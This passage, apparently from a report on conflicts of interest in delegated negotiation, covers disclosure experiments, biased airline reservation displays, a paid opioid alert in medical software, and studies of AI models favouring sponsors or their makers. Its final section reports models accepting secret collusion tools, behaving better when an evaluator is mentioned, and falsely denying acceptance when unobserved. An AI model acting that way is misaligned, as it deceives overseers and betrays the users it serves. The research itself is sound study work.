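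Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coins are worth $16. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict of interest says $20, and the volunteer believes it, so the guess is $4 too high. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $25. The volunteer subtracts $3 and guesses $22, which is $6 too high. Disclosure helps only if clients discount the advice by more than advisers increase their bias.

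*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported later experiments that examined exaggeration and moral licensing more closely and again found that disclosure could backfire. Experiments by Sah and others in 2013 found that clients who trusted the advice less could still feel more pressure to follow it. Refusing advice after the adviser has admitted a conflict can feel like an accusation.

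Disclosure worked better in other experiments. Real advisers and clients may get feedback on past advice, and advisers may face penalties or professional norms. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments with positive results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor receives money from a drug company has a harder problem, because the doctor may sincerely believe in the drug. Cain is defending his own earlier work, though the objection is reasonable.

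In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report a similar coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They found that disclosure could still make the problem worse, and that it might be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This is encouraging for people who buy advice often, but someone who sells one house in twenty years has little chance to punish a bad agent by going elsewhere.

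The Indian agents responded to a disclosure rule by selling something it didn't cover, a practical weakness of disclosure that a coin-jar experiment cannot reproduce. A rule covering every product would be harder to avoid, but clients would still have to know how much to discount the advice. A warning is most useful when the client can easily get a second opinion from someone without the same conflict.

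### How many deals it takes to detect a tilt

Averages can reveal a tilt that no single client could notice, but they need many similar deals. Suppose that prices normally vary by about 10% around what a home's features predict, and that a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a tilt at the usual standard of statistical significance. The researcher would need roughly this many sales by captured delegates, and as many again by loyal ones:

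| Average tilt | Sales needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3% | 170 |
| 1% | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 157,000 |

This assumes that the researcher knows which delegates have a conflict. Barwick and colleagues could sort homes by commission because the MLS recorded it. If some sellers with low official commissions had secretly paid agents in cash, those homes would have sold more easily, and the measured effect of steering would have been smaller. Researchers can therefore mistakenly include secretly paid advisers in the group that is supposed to represent loyal advice.

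An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A 1% loss across 1,000 sales could mean that every agent was slightly lazy or that ten agents each sold a home for nothing. Real cases are less extreme, but widespread weak effort and a few bribes need different remedies.

These methods are least useful for the largest negotiations. A peace treaty or the surrender of a nation's land happens under conditions that rarely recur, so researchers have no large group of similar bargains to compare it with.

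## What regulators found in software that favoured its owner or a paying third party

Estate agents who steer buyers away from low-commission homes don't write the policy down, so Barwick and colleagues had to infer it from hundreds of thousands of listings. Conventional software follows written instructions, so regulators who suspect a program of steering people can look for the rule responsible, and sometimes for the contract under which someone paid for it.

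Regulators have found two kinds of wrongdoing that people often confuse. A company may favour its own products or partners in results it presents as neutral, much like a delegate who owns a stake in the other side. Lawyers and economists call this self-preferencing. A company may also tilt the results towards whoever pays it, like a delegate who takes bribes. A remedy for one may do nothing about the other, as American regulators found with airline tickets.

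### How two airlines ranked everyone's flights

In the mid-1970s several large U.S. airlines began putting computer terminals in travel agents' offices so that agents could look up flights on many airlines, book seats and print tickets. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue used American Airlines' system, SABRE, and agencies with another 27% used United's, Apollo. The airline that owned a system decided the order in which flights appeared.

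The court gave the hypothetical example of a customer who wants to leave Denver for New York at about noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to every competitor's flight, so it treats Frontier's as 30 minutes from the requested time and lists United's first, because it is only 25 minutes away. The screen still shows the true departure times, and a moderately alert agent can see that Frontier's flight is closer to noon. But the screen has room for only eight flights, and a few such adjustments can push a competitor's flight onto the next screen, which the agent sees only after pressing a button.

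The travel agents had no stake in the bias but still passed it on to their customers, who never saw the screen. Agents worked under time pressure and tended to book one of the first flights listed, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004).

The Seventh Circuit thought the advantage looked small, but noted that it apparently brought the owners millions of dollars in extra fares. A small shift in bookings can matter because a flight's profit often depends on its last few passengers. If a flight breaks even with 80 passengers and usually carries 84, a biased display that diverts five of them makes the flight lose money, and the airline may drop the route. The favoured airline can then raise its fares.

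Travel agents and airlines without systems of their own were losing money, and they exposed the practice by complaining to Congress. At Congress's request, the Justice Department and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, started investigating in 1982. Two years later the Board banned biased displays in airline-owned systems and stopped the owners from charging some airlines more than others for a listing. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

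Airlines that owned reservation systems still kept some of their advantage. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described remaining differences that could make it easier and more reliable to book the owner's flights than anyone else's. The operators of the two largest systems said these differences had little effect on bookings, but that they were removing them. The Department of Transportation (1988) discussed a "halo effect", the extra ticket revenue an airline gained simply because a travel agency used its system.

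A ranking rule can also favour an airline without naming it. In the 1990s Apollo adopted a display that favoured connecting flights, the speciality of large hub airlines such as United, over the one-stop flights of smaller airlines. Apollo could list an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank below connections that left up to an hour earlier and arrived later. Alaska estimated the display would cost it $15 million a year. Several airlines owned Apollo by then, and they all agreed to a display that helped United. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, had to revise its rules.

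### Selling the bias after the airlines had left

By 2003 every American airline that had controlled a reservation system had sold its stake. The Department decided that the main reason for the rules had gone, and let most of them expire in January 2004. It kept the ban on biased displays until 31 July.

Once booking systems were separated from the airlines, their operators no longer had a motive to favour their own flights, but they still had one to sell the top places in their listings. The Department expected them to do so. The operators clearly wanted to be free to sell bias, so they must have thought airlines would buy it, and airlines would buy it only if it brought them more bookings.

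Companies and researchers who opposed the ban made several arguments, and the Department answered them:

- **Competitors could respond.** The Mercatus Center, a research group, suggested that Alaska could have outbid United for a better position or cut its fares. The Department replied that Mercatus had not shown this to be practicable, and that agents and travellers would have received misleading information anyway.
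- **Agencies that wanted neutral displays would get them.** Delta made this argument. But systems could hide some of the bias, and many agencies would have found it expensive to switch. A traveller who got a worse flight would probably assume that the better one was full.
- **Agents could check the internet.** In a 2001 survey of agents with internet access, only 13% often used it to look for lower fares.

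The Department also rejected a comparison with grocery shops, which sell the best shelf positions to their suppliers, because shoppers can see the whole shelf.

It repealed the ban despite these answers because it expected the internet to make second opinions so easy to get that serious bias would no longer be profitable. This was reasonable for airline tickets, since a traveller can compare the same flight on several websites. But a person whose AI delegate has negotiated an unusual contract cannot look up the terms another delegate would have obtained.

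### Google, Amazon and the European ban

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting competing services. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

The Commission also investigated Amazon's Buy Box, the panel that features one seller's offer beside the purchase button. It was concerned that Amazon's criteria favoured both its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery services. The first would be self-preferencing, while the second would be closer to selling favour, since those sellers pay Amazon for delivery. Amazon settled in 2022, without a finding that it had broken the law. It promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer and to display a second offer if it differed enough in price or delivery.

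The Digital Markets Act, an EU law adopted in 2022, bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. But a platform's own offer may be the cheapest or the fastest to arrive, in which case putting it first helps the customer. So to show harm to shoppers, an investigator has to compare the featured offer with the one a neutral rule would have picked.

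### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping medical records. Tens of thousands of healthcare providers used it. When a doctor opened a patient's file, the software could display an alert suggesting a test or a treatment, and drug companies paid Practice Fusion to create some of these alerts. The company admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) that it asked an opioid maker for money to create an alert that would increase the maker's sales. Prictor identifies the payer as Purdue Pharma in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (2022).

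The case is the closest precedent for a counterparty paying an AI vendor. The doctor acts for the patient, the drug maker wants to sell to the patient, and the vendor supplies a tool that the doctor trusts.

The two companies began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. They dropped it and developed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which are long-acting and highly addictive. Doctors had become more cautious and were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to change their behaviour. The targets included patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable. Practice Fusion estimated that the drug maker would gain 2,777 patients and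 $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue.

The software company's staff were careful about what they put in writing for the client. One told colleagues to leave the projected return out of the proposal and explain it in person. Another wrote that the goal was to "sell it as a study". The contract, which took effect in March 2016, read like an agreement for a respectable medical project. The drug maker agreed to pay $959,700, and both companies promised to follow national medical guidelines.

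The drug maker's marketing staff then helped to design the alert. One of them proposed a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain, approved the addition of these drugs to the list of treatments. The finished version had three steps:

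1. An alert encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, another alert suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. A final alert suggested making a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, surgery and opioids.

The menu contained no false statement, and a doctor could choose physical therapy as easily as opioids. The bias lay in which patients triggered the menu and in the presentation of opioids as one ordinary choice among several. Two weeks after the contract took effect, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. Employees working on the alert at both companies read it, but they did not build its advice into the alert:

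| Federal guideline | Practice Fusion's alert |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments without opioids | Listed opioids on an equal footing with other treatments |
| Start with immediate-release opioids | Put immediate-release and extended-release opioids in the same menu entry |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Offered them for less severe pain too |
| Consider them only after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Offered them to patients who had never taken an opioid |

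### How much the alert changed

The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. In December 2016 Practice Fusion told the drug maker that doctors were generally shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's data also suggested that the extended-release drugs worked worst, with only 39% of patients on them reporting less pain, though doctors may have given them to patients whose pain was hardest to treat. One of the drug maker's lawyers considered pausing the programme and asked for documents to review. The documents Practice Fusion gathered for her did not explain the programme's commercial aim, and the alert stayed on.

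Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The difference doesn't establish how many prescriptions the alerts caused, because they appeared for patients in pain, and the doctors who saw them most would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway.

Prictor writes that the alert led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions, but Practice Fusion has not admitted this. Under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have to admit that figure in court only if it broke the agreement and did not remedy the breach. STAT's *Without Oversight, Electronic Prescribing Can Harm Patients* (2020) reports that more than 140,000 patients were prescribed opioids after an alert, but does not estimate how many would have received them anyway. A dermatologist who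 had used the software for five years told Bloomberg she did not recall seeing the alert (BloombergQuint, *Health-Records Company Pushed Opioids to Doctors in Secret Deal With Drugmaker*).

Practice Fusion could have measured the alert's effect much better by switching it off in a random half of its clinics. Outsiders couldn't run that experiment because only the vendor controlled which clinics saw the alert.

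### How the scheme came out and what it cost

Prictor found it unclear how investigators learned of the payments. Of four major American fraud investigations into medical software companies, including this one, at least two began with lawsuits by whistle-blowers, who can receive up to 30% of the money the government recovers.

Practice Fusion volunteered nothing, repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling, and tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company that they did not consider it cooperative, and soon afterwards they began to conduct part of the investigation covertly. The company changed its attitude only in 2019, when prosecutors said they were ready to bring charges.

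In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of $25.4 million and the forfeiture of $959,700, the price in the contract. The rest settled civil claims, some of them about thirteen other sponsored alerts and false statements made to get the software certified. Those further claims remain allegations, according to the Department of Justice's announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. This was the first criminal case against a medical-records vendor. Practice Fusion removed its sponsored alerts and agreed to publish documents about the scheme and to let an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

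The law prohibits any payment for recommending something that a federal health programme may pay for, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the payment changed any prescription. The law on employers' payments to union officials likewise prohibits the payment itself.

By the inequality used earlier for the property sale, the deal made financial sense for Practice Fusion only if the company put the chance of punishment below roughly 3.6%, which it may have done. This assumes that the whole $959,700 was profit and counts only the criminal penalty of about $26.4 million. But the employees who made the deal were not risking $26.4 million of their own money. Revenue was urgently needed, according to emails, and the employee credited with closing the sale earned a commission on it.

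Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to charges that included conspiring to pay kickbacks, and a court sentenced it on 28 April 2026. Its offences included paying a health-records platform, according to HHS-OIG's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2026). OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged only the company, not its employees or owners.

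Cases like this one rarely become public. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* found six medical-records vendors that had settled with the government, for a total of $379.8 million, and only one settlement involved influencing what doctors prescribed. The thirteen other sponsored alerts suggest that Practice Fusion, at least, sold this kind of influence regularly.

### Shopping agents supplied by the shop

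Amazon now offers software that can buy products as well as rank them. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, uses other shops' websites to buy products that Amazon doesn't sell, while the customer stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon combined this with other features in "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a customer's shopping history and preferences to recommend and buy products.

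Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that customers don't learn how Amazon's agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertisers affect its recommendations. Amazon could therefore favour its own products and sell favourable treatment to other companies. The paper describes a conflict of interest but offers no measurements showing that the agent's choices are biased.

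A shopper could instead use an agent from another company. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent built on an Anthropic model that shops at both Walmart and Amazon and carries the user's instructions from site to site. It can compare the two, whereas an agent supplied by either shop may never consider what the other sells.

But the marketplace still controls access to its site. It can slow an outside agent down or give it poorer data, and Shahidi and colleagues suggest that some platforms may eventually deal only with their own agents. Amazon has already objected to a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity from using the agent on Amazon in March 2026, after allegations that the company had entered the site without permission. A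 marketplace may have good reasons to exclude an agent, such as security, but if it can exclude every outside agent, it can decide who represents its customers.

Shoppers who bring their own agent must also trust its vendor. Shahidi and colleagues think advertising might pay for some agents entirely. The maker of such an agent wouldn't share Amazon's interest in promoting Amazon's goods, but could still sell recommendations to the highest bidder.

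### What is different about a negotiation

Practice Fusion's deal shows that paying one vendor can be much easier than bribing many individuals. By the end of November 2016, less than five months after its launch, the alert had reached 97,000 healthcare providers without the drug maker having to approach any of them. An AI vendor could change a system prompt just as easily.

The travel agent and the doctor, however, still made the final choice. A better flight was usually in the list, and a better treatment was on the menu. A delegate with authority to sign may never show its principal the alternatives, so its vendor could get away with more bias.

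Moving a flight down the screen did not directly change its fare, and the reservation systems had no information about the most a traveller would pay. An AI delegate that negotiates also influences the terms, and it may have exact information about the worst price its principal would accept. It could leak that price or concede early, and neither would look like a biased ranking.

Favouritism by an AI delegate is also harder to detect. Alaska Airlines could look up its own flights on Apollo, see where they appeared and estimate its losses. It also had the money and the motive to complain. If an AI delegate sells a property for 13 million when it could have got 14 million, the buyer may be the only outsider who knows, and the buyer has saved a million and has good reason to keep quiet. A rejected bidder might complain, but many negotiations have only two sides.

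Investigators cannot read a language model's weights the way they could read a 30-minute penalty or a list of treatments. But the most damaging evidence against Practice Fusion came from emails, sales presentations and a spreadsheet, and a vendor that sells favour to a counterparty still has to agree on a price with someone, which may leave similar records.

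## What tests show when AI models are given a sponsor or judge their own maker

Practice Fusion launched its opioid alert three years after its first talks with its client, and airline programmers had to write each ranking rule by hand. A company whose application runs on a language model may need only a few sentences in the system prompt to favour a sponsor. This also makes favouritism easy to study, because researchers can send a model the same request hundreds of times and change only who is paying.

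### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue running at $1 billion a year, which helps pay for the free version. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so that is less than a dollar per user per year. A 10% commission on one $500 flight would be $50, so a company that wanted more revenue from each user would have a reason to look beyond ordinary advertisements.

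OpenAI keeps the system that chooses ads separate from the one that writes replies. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), this stops a fault in the ad service from delaying an answer. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how a language model interprets the conversation and nominates suitable ads, and how the placements go to auction. Advertisers in this system buy a place beside the answer. But the ad system reads the conversation, and a conversation about a purchase may include the most the user is willing to pay.

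In September 2026 OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents", which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an ad. One click takes the user from an assistant that is supposed to be neutral to an agent that works for the counterparty, though nothing about this is secret.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) collects promises of neutrality that several developers have published. OpenAI's model specification forbids steering the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Anthropic says it does not want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertises its Grok model as "truth-seeking". Finke and Casper found no statement from Google or Alibaba about conflicts of interest in their models.

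The developers made these promises. But many people use the same models through another company's product, such as a travel site's booking assistant, and that company may earn a commission on what the assistant sells.

### A booking agent with a mild instruction

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families as booking agents for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested, but did not order, that the model prioritise those airlines' flights, so a model could put the customer first without disobeying. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, in case a model already preferred some brands.

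In the main experiment, a customer asked for a recommendation and the model had to choose between two flights, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much as the other. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting (many models can either answer at once or write out intermediate reasoning first). Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

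The models differed widely, and their order changed from one experiment to the next:

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when mentioning a sponsored flight | Recommended a sponsored payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 83% | About 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next (Alibaba) | 70% | About 70% | 60–100% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 50% | 89% | 71% |
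| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37% | About 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

If the cheap flight costs $300 and the sponsored one $560, the figures in the first column mean that a customer who always follows the advice would overpay by an average of $216 per booking with Grok and $73 with Claude. Both are large amounts on a $300 purchase.

These models have since had successors, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, and newer models are not necessarily better. Larger models treated customers much better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

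### Richer customers got worse advice

Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's apparent wealth through details such as occupation. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of well-off customers and 49% of poorer ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, at 62 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the flight to both groups at nearly the same rate. Letting the models reason first raised the rate for well-off customers by about 17 points and had no clear overall effect on the rate for poorer ones.

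This could be a crude kind of consideration, since an extra $260 hurts a rich traveller less. To separate concern for the customer from concern for the company, the researchers gave the models exact figures for the customer's funds, from $400 to $200,000, and for the commission, at 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P(sponsored flight) = σ(α − β × *D*/*w* + γ × *rC*)

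Here *D* is the extra price, *w* the customer's wealth, *r* the commission rate and *C* the price of the sponsored flight. The function σ converts any number into a probability. α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, while β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the customer's loss and to the company's commission.

Most AI models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded much less consistently to the commission. This may be partly because a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to respond to a higher commission. In the earlier models of bribery, a human delegate accepts a side deal only if the payment outweighs the risk. But many of the AI models favoured the sponsor on a mere suggestion, and the size of the payment made little difference.

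Some recommendations made no sense even for the company. The models recommended the more expensive flight 21% of the time when the customer had only enough money for the cheaper one, and 31% of the time when the customer could afford neither.

When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most of them recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. A company that puts such an instruction in its system prompt would therefore have to test whether the model follows it.

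### Unrequested offers and undisclosed commissions

In another experiment, the customer had already chosen a flight on an airline that was not a sponsor and just wanted to book it. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial and GPT-5.1 in 88%.

The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, but the models showed bias through tone and omission. Sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored flight should have looked better at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Across all models, 21% of replies that mentioned the sponsored flight left out a price, mostly in older models, and 65% did not say that the airline was a sponsor.

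Claude's 98% in the table is therefore less damning than it looks, because the model described a flight to the customer fairly neutrally and left out the commission. But a company hired as a loyal adviser would still owe the customer that commission under the English rule applied to Cedar.

The last experiments tested whether models would promote services the customer did not need or would be better off without. When a student asked for help with a maths problem, all ten models tried to solve it, but several also promoted a sponsored study service. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25%. The GPT models, which had readily promoted flights, never did. When a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, every model except Claude recommended a sponsored payday lender at least 60% of the time, although the system prompt included an instruction to promote the lenders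 only when necessary for the user's benefit.

### How far the results apply to a negotiator

The models in these experiments followed a suggestion from the company that ran the application. Nobody hid anything from them, and nobody had trained them to favour an airline. Their behaviour is not evidence of a secret agreement, just as a shop assistant who recommends the shop's own brand has not taken a bribe. Whether the customer has been betrayed depends on what the company promised, as with the car dealers in *Hopcraft*.

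The experiments show that a vendor that made such an agreement would have to do little to carry it out. The payer could not count on the result, though, since even Grok recommended the cheaper flight in 17% of trials.

Choosing between two listed fares is also much simpler than negotiating a treaty, and a model might respond differently to a sponsor when it has to argue for someone over many rounds. Wu and colleagues mention that agents with memory and other tools might also behave differently.

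### How models discuss their makers' scandals

The most obvious sponsor an AI model might favor is the company that made it. A business that uses Claude to negotiate a software contract with Anthropic, or GPT to choose between AI suppliers, relies on the model not to favor its maker.

Finke and Casper tested whether AI models favour their own maker when discussing bad publicity. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 models, three from each company, and asked 25 kinds of question, such as whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models graded how favourable each answer was to the company, without being told which model had written it. Finke and Casper registered their method publicly before the experiment, which prevented them from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards.

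A simple average would mislead, because some companies have worse scandals than others. Suppose a company's models score 0.50 for favourability on stories about their maker and 0.45 on stories about everyone else. That could mean only that the maker's scandals were milder. But if the other companies' models score 0.40 and 0.45 on the same two sets of stories, the maker's scandals were in fact worse, and its own models favoured it by about 0.10. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this kind of comparison while adjusting for the story, the question and the grader. They call the result partiality:

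| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A score of 1 would mean that a model always gave its own maker the most favourable answer possible and other companies the least favourable. No usable model could come close to that, so 0.148 is a bigger bias than it sounds. The results for the last three companies are compatible with no bias.

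One of the most favourable answers came from Claude Opus 4.7. A user showed it a blog post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and asked what to do. Claude advised the user to keep the subscription. This advice is defensible on its own, and the bias appears only when it is compared with answers to similar stories about other companies.

Finke and Casper could not determine the cause of the partiality. A company might have trained its model to protect its reputation, or trained it on documents by employees who think well of the company. A model might also have developed the tendency without anyone intending it. At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model showed the least. This could be progress, coincidence, or a sign that newer models recognise when they are being tested. When a damaging story about Anthropic described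 events that happened after their training data ended, Claude models sometimes suspected it had been made up to test them. Dismissing the story for that reason may have made them look more partial.

### Bias in forecasts, career advice and grading

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in questions where the company's identity should make no difference. In one question, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

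The investment might have led a model to consider that company's prospects in particular, so the researchers changed the question. The user now asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models, and quoted a sceptical tweet that happened to tag one company. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still leaned against Google.

An experiment on career advice shows that a model can favour its maker without saying anything false. A user was choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one at another AI company, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it, which is a reason to accept the better-paid offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user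 was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when Anthropic was the new employer.

Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. The other models almost never mentioned one. The coin-jar experiments showed that such a warning helps only if the user knows how much to discount the advice, and here the user would have to guess which papers were missing.

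The bias was easier to remove when software agents graded answers. Betley and colleagues gave each agent four answers to every question, all written by the same model but randomly labelled as the work of different models. A fair grader would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex rated the two labels equally on proofs but favoured the GPT-4o label on a set of everyday questions. Both agents became unbiased once the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers, without the labels. A principal could do the same by removing the parties' names before asking a delegate to compare offers, though few negotiations can stay anonymous for long.

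Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and may have unintentionally chosen questions that suit its biases. But the pro-Anthropic bias also appeared in Finke and Casper's study, which used a different method. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker, since its models showed a small bias in Finke and Casper's study and mostly none in Betley and colleagues' tests.

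The test closest to a negotiator's work is an exploratory one by Betley and colleagues, in which agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If a delegate's only bias were to try less hard for one side, the transcript would contain no biased sentences.

### Changing the favourite with one sentence

A model's preference for its maker may depend on what it is told about its identity. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments, most using a word-association task in which the model assigned positive and negative words to two names. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude each assigned most of the positive words to its own name.

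GPT-4o lost this preference when the researchers used it through the developer API, where no system prompt told it that it was ChatGPT. When they added one sentence saying so, it sorted the words in favour of GPT over Gemini 94% of the time. When they falsely told it that it was Gemini, the figure fell to 0.2%, and its preference between OpenAI and Google also reversed.

Lehr and colleagues then asked for advice on business decisions. In one test, they posed as an executive and had GPT-4o rate a security product on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave the GPT-based version of the product 5.74 and the Gemini-based version 5.62. When it was told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT-based version 5.60 and the Gemini-based version 5.88. Across 24 such tests with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models significantly favoured the option associated with their assigned identity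 in 20. They showed no clear preference in three, and in one Gemini rated a competitor's medical chatbot safer than its own. Telling the models to be neutral made almost no difference.

The rating differences, usually under a quarter of a point, were much smaller than the word-association results, but they could still decide a close contest between two suppliers. The pattern may not have lasted, since these were older models and the later studies found no preference for Google in Gemini.

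If a model favours the company named in its system prompt, the application maker has some control over the model's bias, even without changing the weights. Many companies give a model a new name and personality in their products. A buyer who knows that a branded negotiating agent runs on GPT might watch for a bias towards OpenAI, when a bias towards the brand in the system prompt is more likely.

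### Agents offered an unfair advantage

In all these cases, the sponsor was the vendor or someone it had a deal with. A counterparty might instead try to win over the agent directly during the negotiation. Most research on this is about pressure and trickery, but Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, made their agents an open offer they could refuse.

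Four agents played against each other in one of two games. In *Liar's Bar*, players put cards face down and may lie about what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. In *Cleanup*, players compete to collect apples while sharing the work of cleaning a river. One agent was offered a secret tool, either a private channel for messages to a partner or a set of hints for the two of them. The offer made clear that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted.

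Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. In *Liar's Bar*, partners with a private channel mostly stopped challenging each other, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32.

The refusals depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it in 58% of cases. When they raised ethical concerns in the offer, the larger models that had accepted before almost always refused. They then tested four newer models:

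| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hints, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models refused the openly unfair offers more often, but a real briber has no reason to describe a side deal as unfair. Rewording the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, but their rewordings kept its meaning, while Zeng and Rudzicz removed the part that signalled wrongdoing.

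Claude Sonnet 5 also refused every tool when the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator, even one who could not see the decision. A delegate may therefore behave better when a buyer is obviously testing it than it does later.

Zeng and Rudzicz then asked agents that had accepted a neutrally described tool whether they had accepted it. When the observer could check the record, the agents almost always told the truth. When the observer would see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the tool, the two GPT models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Principals who want to know what their delegate agreed to should therefore keep the records themselves.

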